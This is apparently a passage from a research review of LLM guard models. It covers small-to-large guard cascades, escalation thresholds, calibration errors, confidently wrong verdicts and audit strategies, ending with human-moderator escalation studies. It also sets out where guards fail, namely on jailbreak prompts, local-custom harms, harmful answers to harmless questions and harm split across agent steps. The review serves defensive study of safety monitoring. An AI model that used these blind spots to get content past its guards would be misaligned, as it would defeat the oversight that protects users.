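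#### GLiNER Guard: how much escalation is too much

In *GLiNER Guard*, Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) paired a 147-million-parameter guard with an 8-billion-parameter one and tested several confidence thresholds on PolyGuard, a multilingual benchmark. These are the results for prompts.

| | Share sent to the large guard | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Small guard alone | 0% | 0.662 |
| Escalate below 95% confidence | 43% | 0.774 |
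| Escalate below 99% confidence | 62% | 0.811 |
| Large guard alone | 100% | 0.858 |

Escalating 43% of the prompts produced 57% of the possible improvement. Escalating a random 43% would have produced very roughly 43% of it, so low confidence was a useful signal but not a strong one.

Every escalated prompt goes through both guards, so a cascade saves time only if it escalates a small enough share of prompts. The small guard takes 0.020 seconds for a single request and the large one 0.051. At the 99% threshold, 62% of prompts are escalated, so the average is 0.020 + 0.62 × 0.051, or about 0.052 seconds. When requests arrive one at a time, running the large guard on everything takes about as long and gives a higher F1. The result could differ on a busy server that processes requests in batches. Minko and colleagues leave a fuller analysis of calibration and better routing to future work.

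#### COGNIT-Guard: a penalty for false alarms

Of the cascades in this section, only *COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) weights false alarms and misses differently, and it treats false alarms as worse. Chen built it for a service that answers questions about Chinese law, where people may ask whether posting radical slogans is a crime. A crude guard would refuse many such questions because of the words in them. Chen's formula for choosing the escalation threshold therefore gives a false alarm more than twice the weight of a miss, and it gives every miss the same weight.

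The chosen threshold was 70% confidence. In a live test with 130 queries, the first stage decided 123 and escalated 7, and the system made one mistake. There were no false alarms, and the second stage got all seven of its queries right, so the mistake must have been a violation that the first stage passed with at least 70% confidence. One error is too few to estimate the rate of confident misses reliably, but this design can't correct errors of this kind.

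### Nobody reports which misses were severe

The SafeRoute, GuardChain, GLiNER Guard and COGNIT-Guard papers all report measures such as F1, recall and accuracy, but none breaks down its misses by severity. Chen, for instance, reports 6 misses among 369 violations in the main test but doesn't describe them. Similarly, readers can't tell whether SafeRoute's five additional misses were insults or instructions for making a weapon. *HaloGuard 1.0* does include "high-risk" cases among those to escalate, but it reserves human review for cases where the models remain uncertain.

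Difficulty is a poor substitute for information about potential harm. On HarmBench, SafeRoute and the perfect router both used the large model most often for prompts that present a harmful request with persuasive arguments. They used it much less for a well-known attack that adds a computer-generated string to the request, possibly because the small model had seen many examples in training. In both cases the attacker wants something harmful, and the difference in difficulty comes from the disguise.

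The missing test would be fairly easy to run. Yin and colleagues' set of 988 responses already has expert severity grades, so a researcher could put it through a cascade with and without escalation and report the misses at each severity level. Even a few hundred severe examples would be enough to show whether escalation raised F1 while missing more of the severe cases.

### The case for escalating by difficulty

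There is a good reason for these cascades to escalate by difficulty. A larger guard is useful only where it gives a better verdict than the smaller one, and that can't be inferred from severity. Most death threats, for instance, are easy to judge, so escalating them all would mainly confirm correct decisions.

SafeRoute sent only a fifth of the items to the large model, yet its average F1 across six benchmarks was 0.755, compared with 0.672 for the small model and 0.750 for the large one. A company that can't afford to run a large guard on all its traffic may otherwise run only a small one, and a cascade that ignores severity can still catch more severe content than the small guard would alone.

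An operator can also add severity to a router like SafeRoute's. Once calibrated, the router's score estimates the probability that the large model will correct the small one. The operator can multiply that probability by the severity of the error, as in the rule for fallible reviewers. The error would be a miss if the small model labeled the input safe and a false alarm if it labeled the input harmful.

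Suppose the small guard has passed a disputed insult and a question about which household medicines are deadly together. The large guard has a 30% chance of correcting the verdict on the insult and a 1% chance of correcting the verdict on the medicine question, so SafeRoute would rank the insult first. If missing the insult does 1 unit of harm and missing a poisoner does 1,000, the expected reductions in harm are 0.3 and 10, so the medicine question should go first. The operator keeps the router and changes only the order in which the large guard reviews items.

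### When the kind of harm is new

These cascades rely on the router recognising difficulty in content it has not seen before. In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) tested that ability in routers designed to avoid harmful answers by choosing which of several language models should answer a request. Choosing between guards is a different application, but it also requires predicting from the text which model will fail.

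Their main dataset had answers from 44 models to 393 requests in seven categories of harm. They measured prediction with AUROC, the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen harmful case above a harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5. The score was 0.856 when the training and test requests came from the same categories, but fell to 0.651 when the test categories were missing from the training data.

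Routing also helped less with new categories. The router's rate of harmful answers was 1.5 to 3.6 percentage points lower than the best single model's on familiar categories, but 3.6 to 8.2 points higher on new ones. Bhatti and Vaddina point out that this comparison is unfair to the router, because they picked the best single model using the test results. Against a single model chosen using the training data, the router's median gain on new categories was zero. In most cases, it sent all requests to one model.

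SafeRoute's own results are more encouraging. Lee and colleagues trained the router only on WildGuardMix, and it still found hard items better than the confidence-based methods did on four benchmarks from other sources. But those benchmarks may contain the same kinds of harm as the training data, and they did not test the router on a category missing from that data. An operator therefore can't count on the router to escalate a new and severe kind of misuse. It is safer to send all inputs on that subject to the larger guard until there are enough labelled examples to retrain the router.

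## Guard models that are confident and wrong

A cascade that escalates uncertain verdicts doesn't recheck harmful messages that the guard labels safe with high confidence. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* (2021) calls all of a model's high-confidence errors "unknown unknowns", and uses "known unknowns" for cases where the model's confidence is low.

### How nine guards' confidence compares with their accuracy

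Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guard models on twelve public benchmarks. All nine judge chatbots' answers, and six also judge users' prompts. Every guard's average expected calibration error (ECE) was above 10 points, which Liu and colleagues consider poor. The lowest averages were 14.4 points for prompts, from WildGuard, and 11.4 points for answers, from MD-Judge. Six of the nine guards were overconfident. On a test set of 1,725 prompts, most of the verdicts from Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had a confidence between 90% and 100%.

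Calibration was much worse on jailbreak prompts. The table gives the ECE in points for the six guards that judge prompts.

| Guard | Seven standard prompt sets | Jailbreak prompts | Answers to jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5 | 69.3 | 30.8 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9 | 59.6 | 24.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1 | 46.2 | 20.8 |
| Aegis Defensive | 22.7 | 40.4 | 21.5 |
| Aegis Permissive | 22.0 | 54.4 | 12.1 |
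| WildGuard | 14.4 | 34.9 | 13.1 |

Liu and colleagues suspect that jailbreak prompts differ more from the guards' training data than the answers do. The shortest jailbreaks produced errors at least as large as the longest ones, so length was not the cause.

ECE also counts verdicts that are right more often than their confidence implies, so these figures don't measure overconfidence alone. WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% on the jailbreak prompts, so at most 13.4% of its verdicts were wrong, and overconfidence can explain at most 13.4 of its 34.9 points of ECE. If both figures describe the same verdicts, most of the ECE came from correct verdicts with low confidence. Such underconfidence wastes reviewers' time but doesn't let harm through.

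Miss rates measure more directly what gets past a guard. On the 1,725 prompts, Llama Guard 3 flagged 4.4% of the harmless ones and missed 34.9% of the harmful ones. On ToxicChat, it missed half of the toxic prompts. Liu and colleagues don't report how many of these misses were high-confidence, but most of GuardChain's misses on unfamiliar attacks were.

A guard's calibration also depends on which chatbot it screens. The first Llama Guard had an expected calibration error of 10.5 points on answers from Llama 2 and 49.4 on answers from Solar. Each figure is based on fewer than 70 answers, but the error varied widely between chatbots for most of the guards. A company that replaces its chatbot should therefore test its guard again.

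### A low calibration error with half the harm missed

In Hu's *Safety-Flag* comparison, a general-purpose model chooses whether to flag each item, and its confidence is the probability of the option it chooses. The comparison uses about 200 items from each benchmark. OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of the harmful items but had an expected calibration error (ECE) of only 12.7 points.

Suppose, for example, that a guard calls 100 messages safe with 80% confidence, and 80 of them are safe. The guard is perfectly calibrated on this group, yet it is wrong about all 20 harmful messages. Hu also calculated the ECE separately for each kind of item, and OLMo's was 31.0 points on harmful items and 6.3 on harmless ones.

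The average would be even more misleading on live traffic. If 1% of messages were harmful and OLMo performed as it did in the test, its overall ECE would be at most about 6.5 points. It would appear twice as well calibrated as in the test but would still miss 54% of the harmful messages.

Some of OLMo's misses reflect a bias toward the letter B rather than an assessment of the item. In Hu's prompt, "flag" was option A and "do not flag" was option B. When Hu swapped the letters, OLMo's miss rate on a benchmark of moral judgments fell from 80% to 2%, and its false-alarm rate rose from 3% to 73%.

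Hu also tested four dedicated guards on six of the benchmarks. Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, although both flagged fewer than 5% of the harmless ones. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, while one of the benchmarks has 14 categories, so many of its misses are harms it wasn't designed to catch. Those misses still matter to an operator who uses ShieldGemma as the only guard. WildGuard missed only 10.9% and Aegis 16.7%, but their training data overlapped with part of the test.

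These are small, older models (7 to 9 billion parameters), so their exact rates are weak evidence about the guards that large AI companies use now. But newer models still miss a lot on this test. OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini missed 19.4% of the harmful items. Operators also can't see the probabilities behind its verdicts, so they can only ask the model how confident it is.

### What temperature scaling changes

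Temperature scaling divides a guard's logits by a constant, T, which the operator fits on labelled examples. The best T for Hu's six general-purpose models ranged from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama-3.1-8B, and the correction reduced their ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6. The next table applies a T of 2.7 to an imaginary guard's logits for three messages it classified as safe.

| Message | Difference between the logits | Confidence before | Confidence after |
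|---|---|---|---|
| A disputed insult | 1.0 | 73% | 59% |
| A question about a violent video game | 2.5 | 92% | 72% |
| A poisoner's question about medicines | 5.0 | 99% | 86% |

All three confidences fall, but dividing by the same positive constant can't change their order or the verdicts, so an operator who can review only one case still chooses the insult.

With a fixed threshold, however, the correction changes which messages the guardrail escalates. If it escalates everything below 90% confidence, it escalates only the insult before the correction but all three messages afterwards. Reviewers then see the poisoner's question, along with every other message whose original confidence was below 99.7%. If that is too many messages to review, the operator has to lower the threshold, and the poisoner's question is again among the last to reach a reviewer.

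Hu's results show that a better-calibrated confidence score can be worse at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. When OLMo stated its confidence on a scale from 1 to 10, its ECE was only 4.0 points, but the stated confidence separated right from wrong verdicts less well than the probability taken from its logits. The same was true of all six models.

The value of T also depends on the examples used to fit it. When Liu and colleagues fitted T on one benchmark and applied it to the others, Llama Guard 3's average ECE on prompts stayed at 16.1 points. Fitting T on 100 examples from the same source as a test set reduced the ECE on that set from 20.5 to 16.4.

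Liu and colleagues had more success on jailbreak prompts with contextual calibration, which can change verdicts. It divides each label's probability by the probability the guard gives that label for a blank input. Llama Guard 3 gives a blank prompt a 90.5% probability of being safe, so the correction has the same effect as lowering its blocking cut-off from 0.5 to 0.095. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) independently found in *SEA-SafeguardBench* that Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma reached their best F1 with a cut-off of about 0.1. A cut-off of 0.1 catches harmful prompts that the guard gives a 0.1 to 0.5 probability of being unsafe, but it still misses a harmful prompt rated 0.01.

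### Why a guard can be sure about unfamiliar content

A guard with two labels has no way to mark an input as unlike anything in its training data. Its two probabilities must add up to 1, and many guards default to "safe". WildGuard, for example, rates a blank prompt 99.5% safe. A harmful message with none of the signals a guard has learned may get a similar score. Developers can instead train a guard to default to "unsafe". Aegis Defensive rates the same blank prompt only 29.4% safe.

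A classifier can also learn the wrong signal because of gaps in its training data. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) describes a classifier trained on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Colour separates the two groups perfectly, so the classifier may learn to rely on it and confidently label a white dog as a cat.

Guards' performance also varies with language and local context. Tasawong and colleagues tested guards on prompts and answers in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. They scored how well each guard ranked harmful items above harmless ones, with 100 as the maximum. On general safety topics, the average score for prompts was 5.7 points lower in the Southeast Asian languages than in English. Among English prompts, the average was about 36 points lower for requests whose harm depends on local customs and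 taboos than for prompts with a clear intent that mention local places or people. Part of that drop probably reflects the smaller share of harmful prompts in the local-customs set, which lowers this score by itself.

The benchmark also has a "sensitive" label for content that is neither clearly safe nor clearly harmful, including items on which the annotators had no clear majority. All three guard models that Tasawong and colleagues examined often rated these items clearly safe or clearly harmful, although the team had expected middling scores. Escalation based on uncertainty would therefore miss some of the disputed cases it is meant to find.

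A guard model meant to classify an answer may also be influenced by the question. When Liu and colleagues replaced chatbots' answers with a blank, Llama Guard 3 gave the blank an average 62.9% probability of being safe after a harmless question and 16.4% after a harmful one. It is therefore likely to miss harmful answers to harmless questions. Tasawong and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 misclassified over 99% of such pairs, often labeling both the question and the answer safe. But they counted sensitive answers as harmful, so some of these cases are open to dispute.

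With AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer, harm can also be spread over several steps that each look innocent. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) collected 2,653 such harmful tasks in *AgentHazard* and tested four guards on the task descriptions. When the guards saw only the first step, they flagged between 0.9% and 4.1% of the tasks. Passing the first step may often be correct, since it may contain nothing harmful. But when the guards saw all the steps together, they still flagged only 15% to 27%.

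Three of those guards were versions of Qwen3Guard with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. When given all the steps, they flagged 16.6%, 15.3% and 16.2% of the tasks, so escalating from the smallest to the largest would have gained almost nothing. Feng and colleagues suspect that the training data limits these guards more than their size does. They report only the verdicts, so it is unclear how many of the misses were made with high confidence.

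### Searching for unknown unknowns

The problem is older than guard models built on language models. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011) studied a classifier that kept advertisements off web pages containing hate speech. They estimated that fewer than one page in 1,000 contained any. Even at one in 1,000, a classifier that correctly labels 95% of hateful pages and 95% of harmless ones would miss only one hateful page for every 20,000 pages it classifies. Someone checking pages at random would find about 1,000 false alarms for each miss.

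Attenberg and colleagues paid crowdworkers to find web pages that the classifier got wrong, with a bonus of up to 50 cents that increased with the classifier's confidence in the wrong answer. Other people then checked the submissions. Checking the pages the classifier was unsure about would have turned up more errors but, as they point out, not the confident ones.

A search for a classifier's misses has to ask for them specifically. In the first designs, participants found it easier to submit harmless pages that the classifier flagged than hateful pages that it passed, so the researchers split the search into two tasks.

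In the final design, 27% of the pages that participants submitted for the hate-speech classifier exposed an error, compared with 9% of pages in a sample drawn equally from each confidence range. For a second classifier, which detected adult content, the figures were just over 25% and 16%. In a quarter of the errors that participants found, the classifier had called the page harmless with 100% confidence. Because participants chose the pages, these percentages measure how productive the search was, not how common such errors are on the web.

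The errors also shared patterns, which Lakkaraju and colleagues used to build a search method. Their algorithm groups a model's confident verdicts by content and confidence, and a person checks one item from each group. The algorithm then favours groups where earlier checks found errors, but still occasionally tries groups with few checks. In a test with pictures of cats and dogs, the method did better than checking at random or starting with the least confident verdicts.

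Lakkaraju and colleagues created the blind spot by removing some kinds of picture from the training data, so the errors were bound to cluster. They acknowledge that no method can beat blind search if the available features don't distinguish the errors from other items. A guardrail operator could group the messages the guard model passed by subject, language and type of user, but that would help only if the misses were concentrated in some of those groups.

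*A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* combines human and automated search. Its method learns readable rules that approximate how a model reaches its confident verdicts, then presents them to crowd workers as a challenge. For a guard, such a rule might be that messages mentioning homework are safe, so a tester could start by looking for harmful messages that mention homework.

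### Auditing what the guard has passed

An operator can also audit the guard by having people check a sample of the messages it passed, regardless of how confident it was. How many harmful messages they find depends on how common such messages are in the sample.

| Harmful share of the messages checked | Expected finds in 1,000 checks | Chance of finding at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
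|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 | Over 99.9% | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 63% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 10% | About 30,000 |

At the labelling speeds Ding and colleagues reported, 30,000 checks would take 333 to 1,200 hours. A smaller audit that finds nothing isn't very reassuring. If 1,000 random checks find no harmful messages, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, or 3,000 harmful messages in every million the guard passes.

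An audit finds many more harmful messages when it concentrates on severe subjects. Suppose the guard has passed a million messages, 100 of them harmful, and a topic filter selects 8,000 that concern poisons, weapons or suicide. If those 8,000 include 80 of the harmful messages, checking 1,000 of them at random will find 10 on average, while checking 1,000 from the full million will find 0.1. The filter has to select by subject, not by the guard's score, or it will leave out the harmful messages that the guard confidently misclassified.

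The audit still misses 70 of the 80, so it is mainly useful for showing how much the guard underrates the subject. The operator can then lower the cut-off for that subject or send everything on it to a stronger judge.

The other 20 harmful messages are among the 992,000 that the filter left out. A random audit of 1,000 of those messages would find 0.02 harmful ones on average, so it would probably miss all 20. It could still reveal a large category of harm that nobody had thought to include in the filter.

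### Signals that don't come from the same guard

A second guard helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first. On Hu's test, Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items and WildGuard missed 10.9%. If their errors were independent, only 3.8% of the harmful items would get past both. If Llama Guard 3 missed every item that WildGuard missed, adding it would catch nothing new. Blocking whatever either guard flags would also raise the false alarm rate, to about 17% if false alarms were independent too.

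Guards with similar training tend to miss the same things. In the SafeRoute data, the small and large Llama Guards shared 73 misses, about twice the 36 expected if their errors were independent. An operator choosing a second guard should therefore use labelled examples to count the misses it shares with the first, because good individual scores don't show whether combining the guards helps.

A guard that is badly wrong about a prompt may still classify the chatbot's harmful answer correctly. For the six guards that classified both, the average ECE was 51 points on jailbreak prompts and 20 on the answers to them. The experiment with blank answers shows, however, that the two classifications aren't fully independent. For agents, the whole sequence of actions contains information that no single step does, although current guards make little use of it.

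User reports are more independent still, because a person who reports a post has seen the content and doesn't know the guard's score. They work best on public platforms, because in a private conversation with a chatbot, the only person who could report a dangerous answer may be the one who asked for it.

### What reviewing the uncertain half still achieves

Uncertainty-based escalation can still help. Hu simulated a review of the least confident half of the verdicts and counted the errors left in the other half. For every general-purpose model, fewer errors remained than if a random half had been reviewed. The last column is calculated from the first two, and random review would find 50% of the errors.

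| Model | Errors without review | Errors in the unreviewed half | Share of all errors that review finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 4.4% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.5% | 8.4% | 80% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 8.4% | 76% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.5% | 12.0% | 76% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4% | 33.2% | 64% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 24.7% | 62% |

Low confidence predicted errors very well for the best model but only weakly for OLMo, which got 24.7% of its unreviewed verdicts wrong. That figure includes false alarms, but misses made up about 85% of OLMo's errors before review, so most of the remaining errors were probably harmful items marked as safe. Gemma had a higher ECE than OLMo but benefited more from review, so an operator can't use ECE to predict how well an uncertainty queue will work.

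Few services could review half of their traffic. Reviewing a fifth would find 57% of Qwen2.5-32B's errors and 28% of OLMo's. Hu didn't report this experiment for the four dedicated guards. The test also counts every error equally, so it can't show whether the remaining errors were mild or severe.

Hu also tried dividing the reviews evenly among the seven benchmarks, taking the least confident half of each. OLMo's remaining error rate fell from 24.7% to 19.3% with the same number of reviews, probably because OLMo was confidently wrong about much of some benchmarks, including one in which it missed 94% of the harmful items, and a single queue seldom reached those errors. The same change helped Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma and made the other three models worse by at most 1.3 points. A live service could similarly reserve some reviews for each subject, including subjects on which the guard is always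 confident.

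## Sending uncertain content to human moderators: the Jigsaw and Zefr experiments

Some of the best evidence for uncertainty-based escalation comes from content moderation, where the second judge is a person. Many platforms have sent moderators the comments with the highest toxicity scores. Researchers at Google and Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds tools against online abuse, compared this with sending the comments the classifier is least sure about (Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues, 2021, *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*). Moderators corrected far more mistakes under the second method.

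### How Jigsaw and Google ran the comparison

The team trained its classifiers on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages and tested them on two sets of comments. One came from the same Wikipedia pages, where 9.6% of comments were toxic. The other came from about 50 English-language news sites, where 2.5% were toxic. The news comments differed from the training data, as content on a live service can, because they covered different subjects and contained more new slang and disguised spellings.

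All five classifiers were versions of BERT, an early language model. One was plain BERT, and the other four each added a technique for estimating uncertainty, such as averaging the scores of ten separately trained copies. Each classifier gave every comment a probability p of being toxic. A simulated moderator, who was always right, then checked a fixed share of the comments, from 0.1% to 20%, and the classifier decided the rest.

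The toxicity strategy sent the moderator the comments with the highest p, while the uncertainty strategy sent those with the highest p(1 − p), which peaks at p = 0.5 and falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

To see how well each strategy used the moderator's time, Kivlichan and colleagues calculated its review efficiency, the share of checked comments that the classifier had got wrong. The accuracy of classifier and moderator together is then

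combined accuracy = classifier's accuracy + share reviewed × review efficiency

Plain BERT classified 92.3% of the Wikipedia comments correctly. If a moderator checks 1% of the comments and BERT misclassified 40% of those, correcting the errors raises the combined accuracy to 92.7%.

### What the moderators gained

Reviewing by uncertainty raised review efficiency by more than 30 percentage points. At 30 points, a moderator who can check 1% of comments corrects three more errors in every 1,000 comments. That is modest compared with the 77 errors plain BERT made per 1,000, but it takes no extra work. The AUROC of the combined system rose by about 0.01. On the Wikipedia comments, changing the review order improved AUROC more than any change of classifier did, at every review capacity.

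In *Efficient, Uncertainty-based Moderation of Neural Networks Text Classifiers*, Andersen and Maalej (2022) also found that uncertainty-based review reduced moderators' workload, by up to 73.3% in tests of three classifiers on three datasets. But they compared it with random review, which is easier to beat than a toxicity ranking.

In the Jigsaw study, choosing comments for review by toxicity sometimes gave higher combined accuracy than choosing them by uncertainty. This happened on Wikipedia comments once moderators could check more than about 10% of them. On the news comments, one of the toxicity-ranked systems had the highest accuracy at 5%, at least among classifiers with standard training. Choosing by uncertainty gave higher AUROC throughout.

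### Why the highest scores make a poor queue

If a classifier is well calibrated, only one in 100 of the comments it scores at 0.99 is harmless. A moderator who starts with those comments will almost always agree with the classifier. The classifier is wrong on half of the comments it scores at 0.5.

A moderator who can review more comments works further down the toxicity ranking and reaches those that BERT flagged with less confidence. Many of these are false alarms, which Kivlichan and colleagues say is probably why the toxicity strategy catches up.

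The two queues also let moderators correct different mistakes. If the classifier blocks comments that score above 0.5, a moderator who starts with the highest toxicity scores can correct only false alarms until all the flagged comments are done. The uncertainty queue also includes comments that score just below 0.5, so the moderator can catch some toxic comments that would have stayed up. This is an advantage for an operator who worries about harm, although the moderator still won't reach a toxic comment that scores 0.02.

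However, the result depends on letting the classifier remove comments by itself, and some sites allow only moderators to remove anything. The next table shows the expected reduction in loss from a review under both arrangements, if a miss and a false alarm each count as a loss of 1 and the review itself adds no loss.

| Toxicity score | Classifier removes comments above 0.5 | Only a moderator can remove comments |
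|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

On sites where only moderators remove comments, the comment scored 0.98 for toxicity stays up until a moderator reviews it, so it should be reviewed first. Kivlichan and colleagues suggest that moderators on such sites review a mixture of high-toxicity and high-uncertainty comments. Under the escalation rule, however, ranking comments only by how likely they are to be toxic would be best, as long as all toxic comments are equally harmful.

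### The toxicity score does not measure severity

The toxicity score in this study estimates how likely a comment is to be toxic, not how severe it is, so a comment that almost everyone finds rude can score higher than a veiled threat. The study therefore compared ranking by uncertainty with ranking by likelihood, and it gives no evidence about ranking by severity.

The same ambiguity affects the commercial version of such scores, which publishers have been able to get from Jigsaw's *Perspective API*. Jigsaw will close the service on December 31, 2026. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave a discussion. The service has separate scores for threats and for severe toxicity.

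The researchers could have tested severity with the data they had. The dataset catalogue for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, lists separate labels for threats and severe toxicity in both the Wikipedia and the news comments. Anyone with the original classifiers could rerun the comparison and count how many threats each review order leaves on the site.

The study counts a missed threat and a wrongly flagged joke as one error each. Accuracy is a particularly weak guide when toxic comments are rare. A classifier that called every news comment harmless would have been right 97.5% of the time, while plain BERT with standard training was right 96.3% of the time. BERT's AUROC fell from 0.973 on Wikipedia to 0.780 on the news sites, but its expected calibration error improved from 2.5 points to 1.3. An operator who watched only accuracy and calibration would have thought the classifier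 did better on the unfamiliar news comments.

Kivlichan and colleagues also warn about confident mistakes. A classifier may learn to treat certain words as toxic and then confidently flag a slur that a group has reclaimed, or a comment that quotes abuse to condemn it. The team tried focal loss, a training method that gives more weight to difficult examples. On the news comments, focal loss raised plain BERT's AUROC to 0.801 but made BERT's uncertainty less useful for predicting its errors.

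### Zefr's model for predicting mistakes

Zefr, a Los Angeles company that checks online content for advertisers, studied a newer version of the problem, in which a large language model makes the first decision. Bachar and colleagues trained a second, much simpler model, which they call a meta-model, to predict whether the first model's decision was right.

The language model answers each moderation question with a single digit. It gives 0 for no, 1 for yes, 2 if the evidence is inconclusive and 3 if the definition is. It also states its confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. The meta-model doesn't read the content. It uses three sources of information about the answer:

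- the probabilities behind the digit, including the highest one, the gap between the top two, and the entropy of the top five
- the stated confidence
- whether the language model chose 2 or 3

Many of these inputs overlap, so Bachar and colleagues combined them with ridge regression, which computes a weighted sum and keeps the weights small. They then converted the sum into a probability that the verdict is right. They also asked the language model to reason step by step and measured how uncertain that reasoning was, but they left those measurements out because the reasoning inflated the model's confidence and harmed its calibration.

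They tested the system on two datasets. One is a public OpenAI set of 1,680 English texts labeled for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. The other has 1,500 short videos in 12 languages and covers death, injury and war; drugs, alcohol and tobacco; and content involving children.

On the texts, the meta-model separated GPT-4o mini's right verdicts from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.935, compared with 0.836 for the best single measure of uncertainty. For GPT-4o the improvement was negligible, from 0.905 to 0.906. Results on the videos were mixed, and with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite the AUROC fell from 0.752 to 0.683.

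The next table lists some of the published costs, with the number of reviews in brackets. The middle column uses whichever single uncertainty measure had the lowest cost.

| First model and data | No reviews | Best single measure | Meta-model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, texts | $127 | $132 (331) | $38 (148) |
| GPT-4o, texts | $127 | $74 (275) | $51 (151) |
| Qwen3-14B, texts | $127 | $98 (84) | $56 (205) |
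| GPT-4o mini, videos | $42 | $37 (107) | $22 (80) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, videos | $42 | $51 (90) | $40 (20) |
| Llama 3.2 11B, videos | $42 | $38 (33) | $39 (78) |

In the Gemini row, the meta-model was worse at picking out errors but still reduced the cost, mainly by escalating 20 videos instead of 90. Reviews are very expensive in this calculation, so a system can save money just by sending fewer videos for review.

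### When a review costs almost as much as a mistake

Bachar and colleagues put the cost of a review at 0.64 times that of an undetected error. They calculated the cost of a review by multiplying reviewers' time by their hourly pay, and estimated the cost of an error from the customers Zefr would lose over it. With no reviews, the 45 errors in the video test cost $42, or about 93 cents each, so a review costs about 60 cents.

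By the escalation rule, a review at that ratio is worthwhile only if the verdict has more than a 64% chance of being wrong. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves the equivalent result for confidence, which is that the best threshold is 1 minus the ratio of review cost to error cost. The system should therefore escalate when its confidence is below 36%.

Zefr's threshold came out higher. The team tried values from 35% to 70% on examples it had set aside, and the best was always near 50%. Part of the explanation lies in the cost formula:

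cost = errors trusted + (0.64 − 1) × errors reviewed + 0.64 × correct verdicts reviewed

An error that gets through adds 1 to the total, and one that a reviewer catches subtracts 0.36. Catching an error therefore lowers the total by 1.36, but it should lower it by only 0.36, which is the penalty of 1 for the error minus the penalty of 0.64 for the review. The formula counts each caught error twice, once as harm avoided and again as a credit. Under this formula, a review breaks even at a 32% chance of error, or 68% confidence.

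The tuned threshold lies between 36% and 68%. Random variation may explain the rest of the difference, because the team chose the threshold using only about 160 videos and 700 text verdicts, and small changes near the best threshold usually have little effect on the cost.

The double counting has a large effect on the savings. With GPT-4o mini on the videos, the meta-model escalated 80 verdicts. Each review cost 0.64 times as much as an error, so the reviews cost as much as 51 errors, but the test contained only 45. Trusting every verdict would have been cheaper, even if the reviewers had corrected every error. On the texts, the 148 reviews cost as much as 95 errors and, judging by the published F1 scores, corrected about 100, so the system roughly broke even.

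The meta-model was still better at finding GPT-4o mini's errors in the texts. About two-thirds of the verdicts it escalated were wrong, compared with about a third under the best single measure. But human review is still hard to justify at Zefr's prices. If two-thirds of a batch of yes-or-no verdicts are wrong, the company can reverse them all without paying reviewers, leaving only a third wrong. When there are two possible answers and every error costs the same, the cheaper of trusting a verdict and reversing it has an expected cost of at most 0.5, compared with 0.64 for a review.

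### One price for every kind of error

Human review becomes worthwhile once errors cost much more than reviews, and how much more they cost depends on their severity. If an error costs ten times Zefr's estimate, a review is worth its cost when the chance of error is above 6.4%. If an error costs 100 times the estimate, that threshold falls to 0.64%.

The OpenAI dataset has separate labels for ordinary sexual content and for sexual content involving minors. Under Zefr's single price, the system would accept a verdict on either kind of content with a 3% chance of being wrong. If an error about minors were 100 times as bad, a human moderator should review that verdict, because the expected loss from accepting it would be nearly five times the cost of a review.

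Zefr prompted the language model to act as a "meticulous Chief Marketing Officer" and set the cost of an error at what the company loses when a customer leaves. That is a reasonable way to price errors when the concern is a cigarette advert next to a children's cartoon, but it doesn't count harm to the people who see the content or appear in it.

Bachar and colleagues acknowledge that their model ignores how real costs vary with severity. They varied the ratio of review cost to error cost from 0.4 to 0.9 and saw the same general pattern. But even at 0.4, an error is only 2.5 times as costly as a review, so the test didn't cover errors as serious as missing a threat to someone's life.

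Adding severity to this system would take little new engineering. The language model already judges each category separately, and the meta-model already estimates the chance of error, so the operator would only need to set a different threshold for each category. Checking whether the meta-model's estimates are accurate enough would be harder. To be 95% confident that a category's error rate is below 0.64%, the operator would have to check about 470 verdicts without finding a mistake, and the whole text dataset has 1,680 texts.

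#### Telling a language model what an error costs

An operator might also skip the meta-model, tell the language model how serious an error is, and let it decide when to escalate to a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested this with eight language models on recorded human decisions, including whether Wikipedia comments were toxic. Each model made a prediction, then either acted on it or escalated the case. In most tests, the prompt included a simple rule for the case and how often that rule was right.

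With no instructions about cost, the models escalated at very different levels of stated accuracy. GPT-5-mini escalated about half its decisions when the stated accuracy was 53%, while Llama 4 Maverick escalated about half when it was 92%. Larger models were not consistently more or less cautious.

The researchers then told two models that a wrong decision cost four times as much as an escalation, which makes 75% the right threshold.

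| | No cost given | Cost given | Cost given, with more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.0% | 63.9% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 64.7% | 75.8% | 87.1% |

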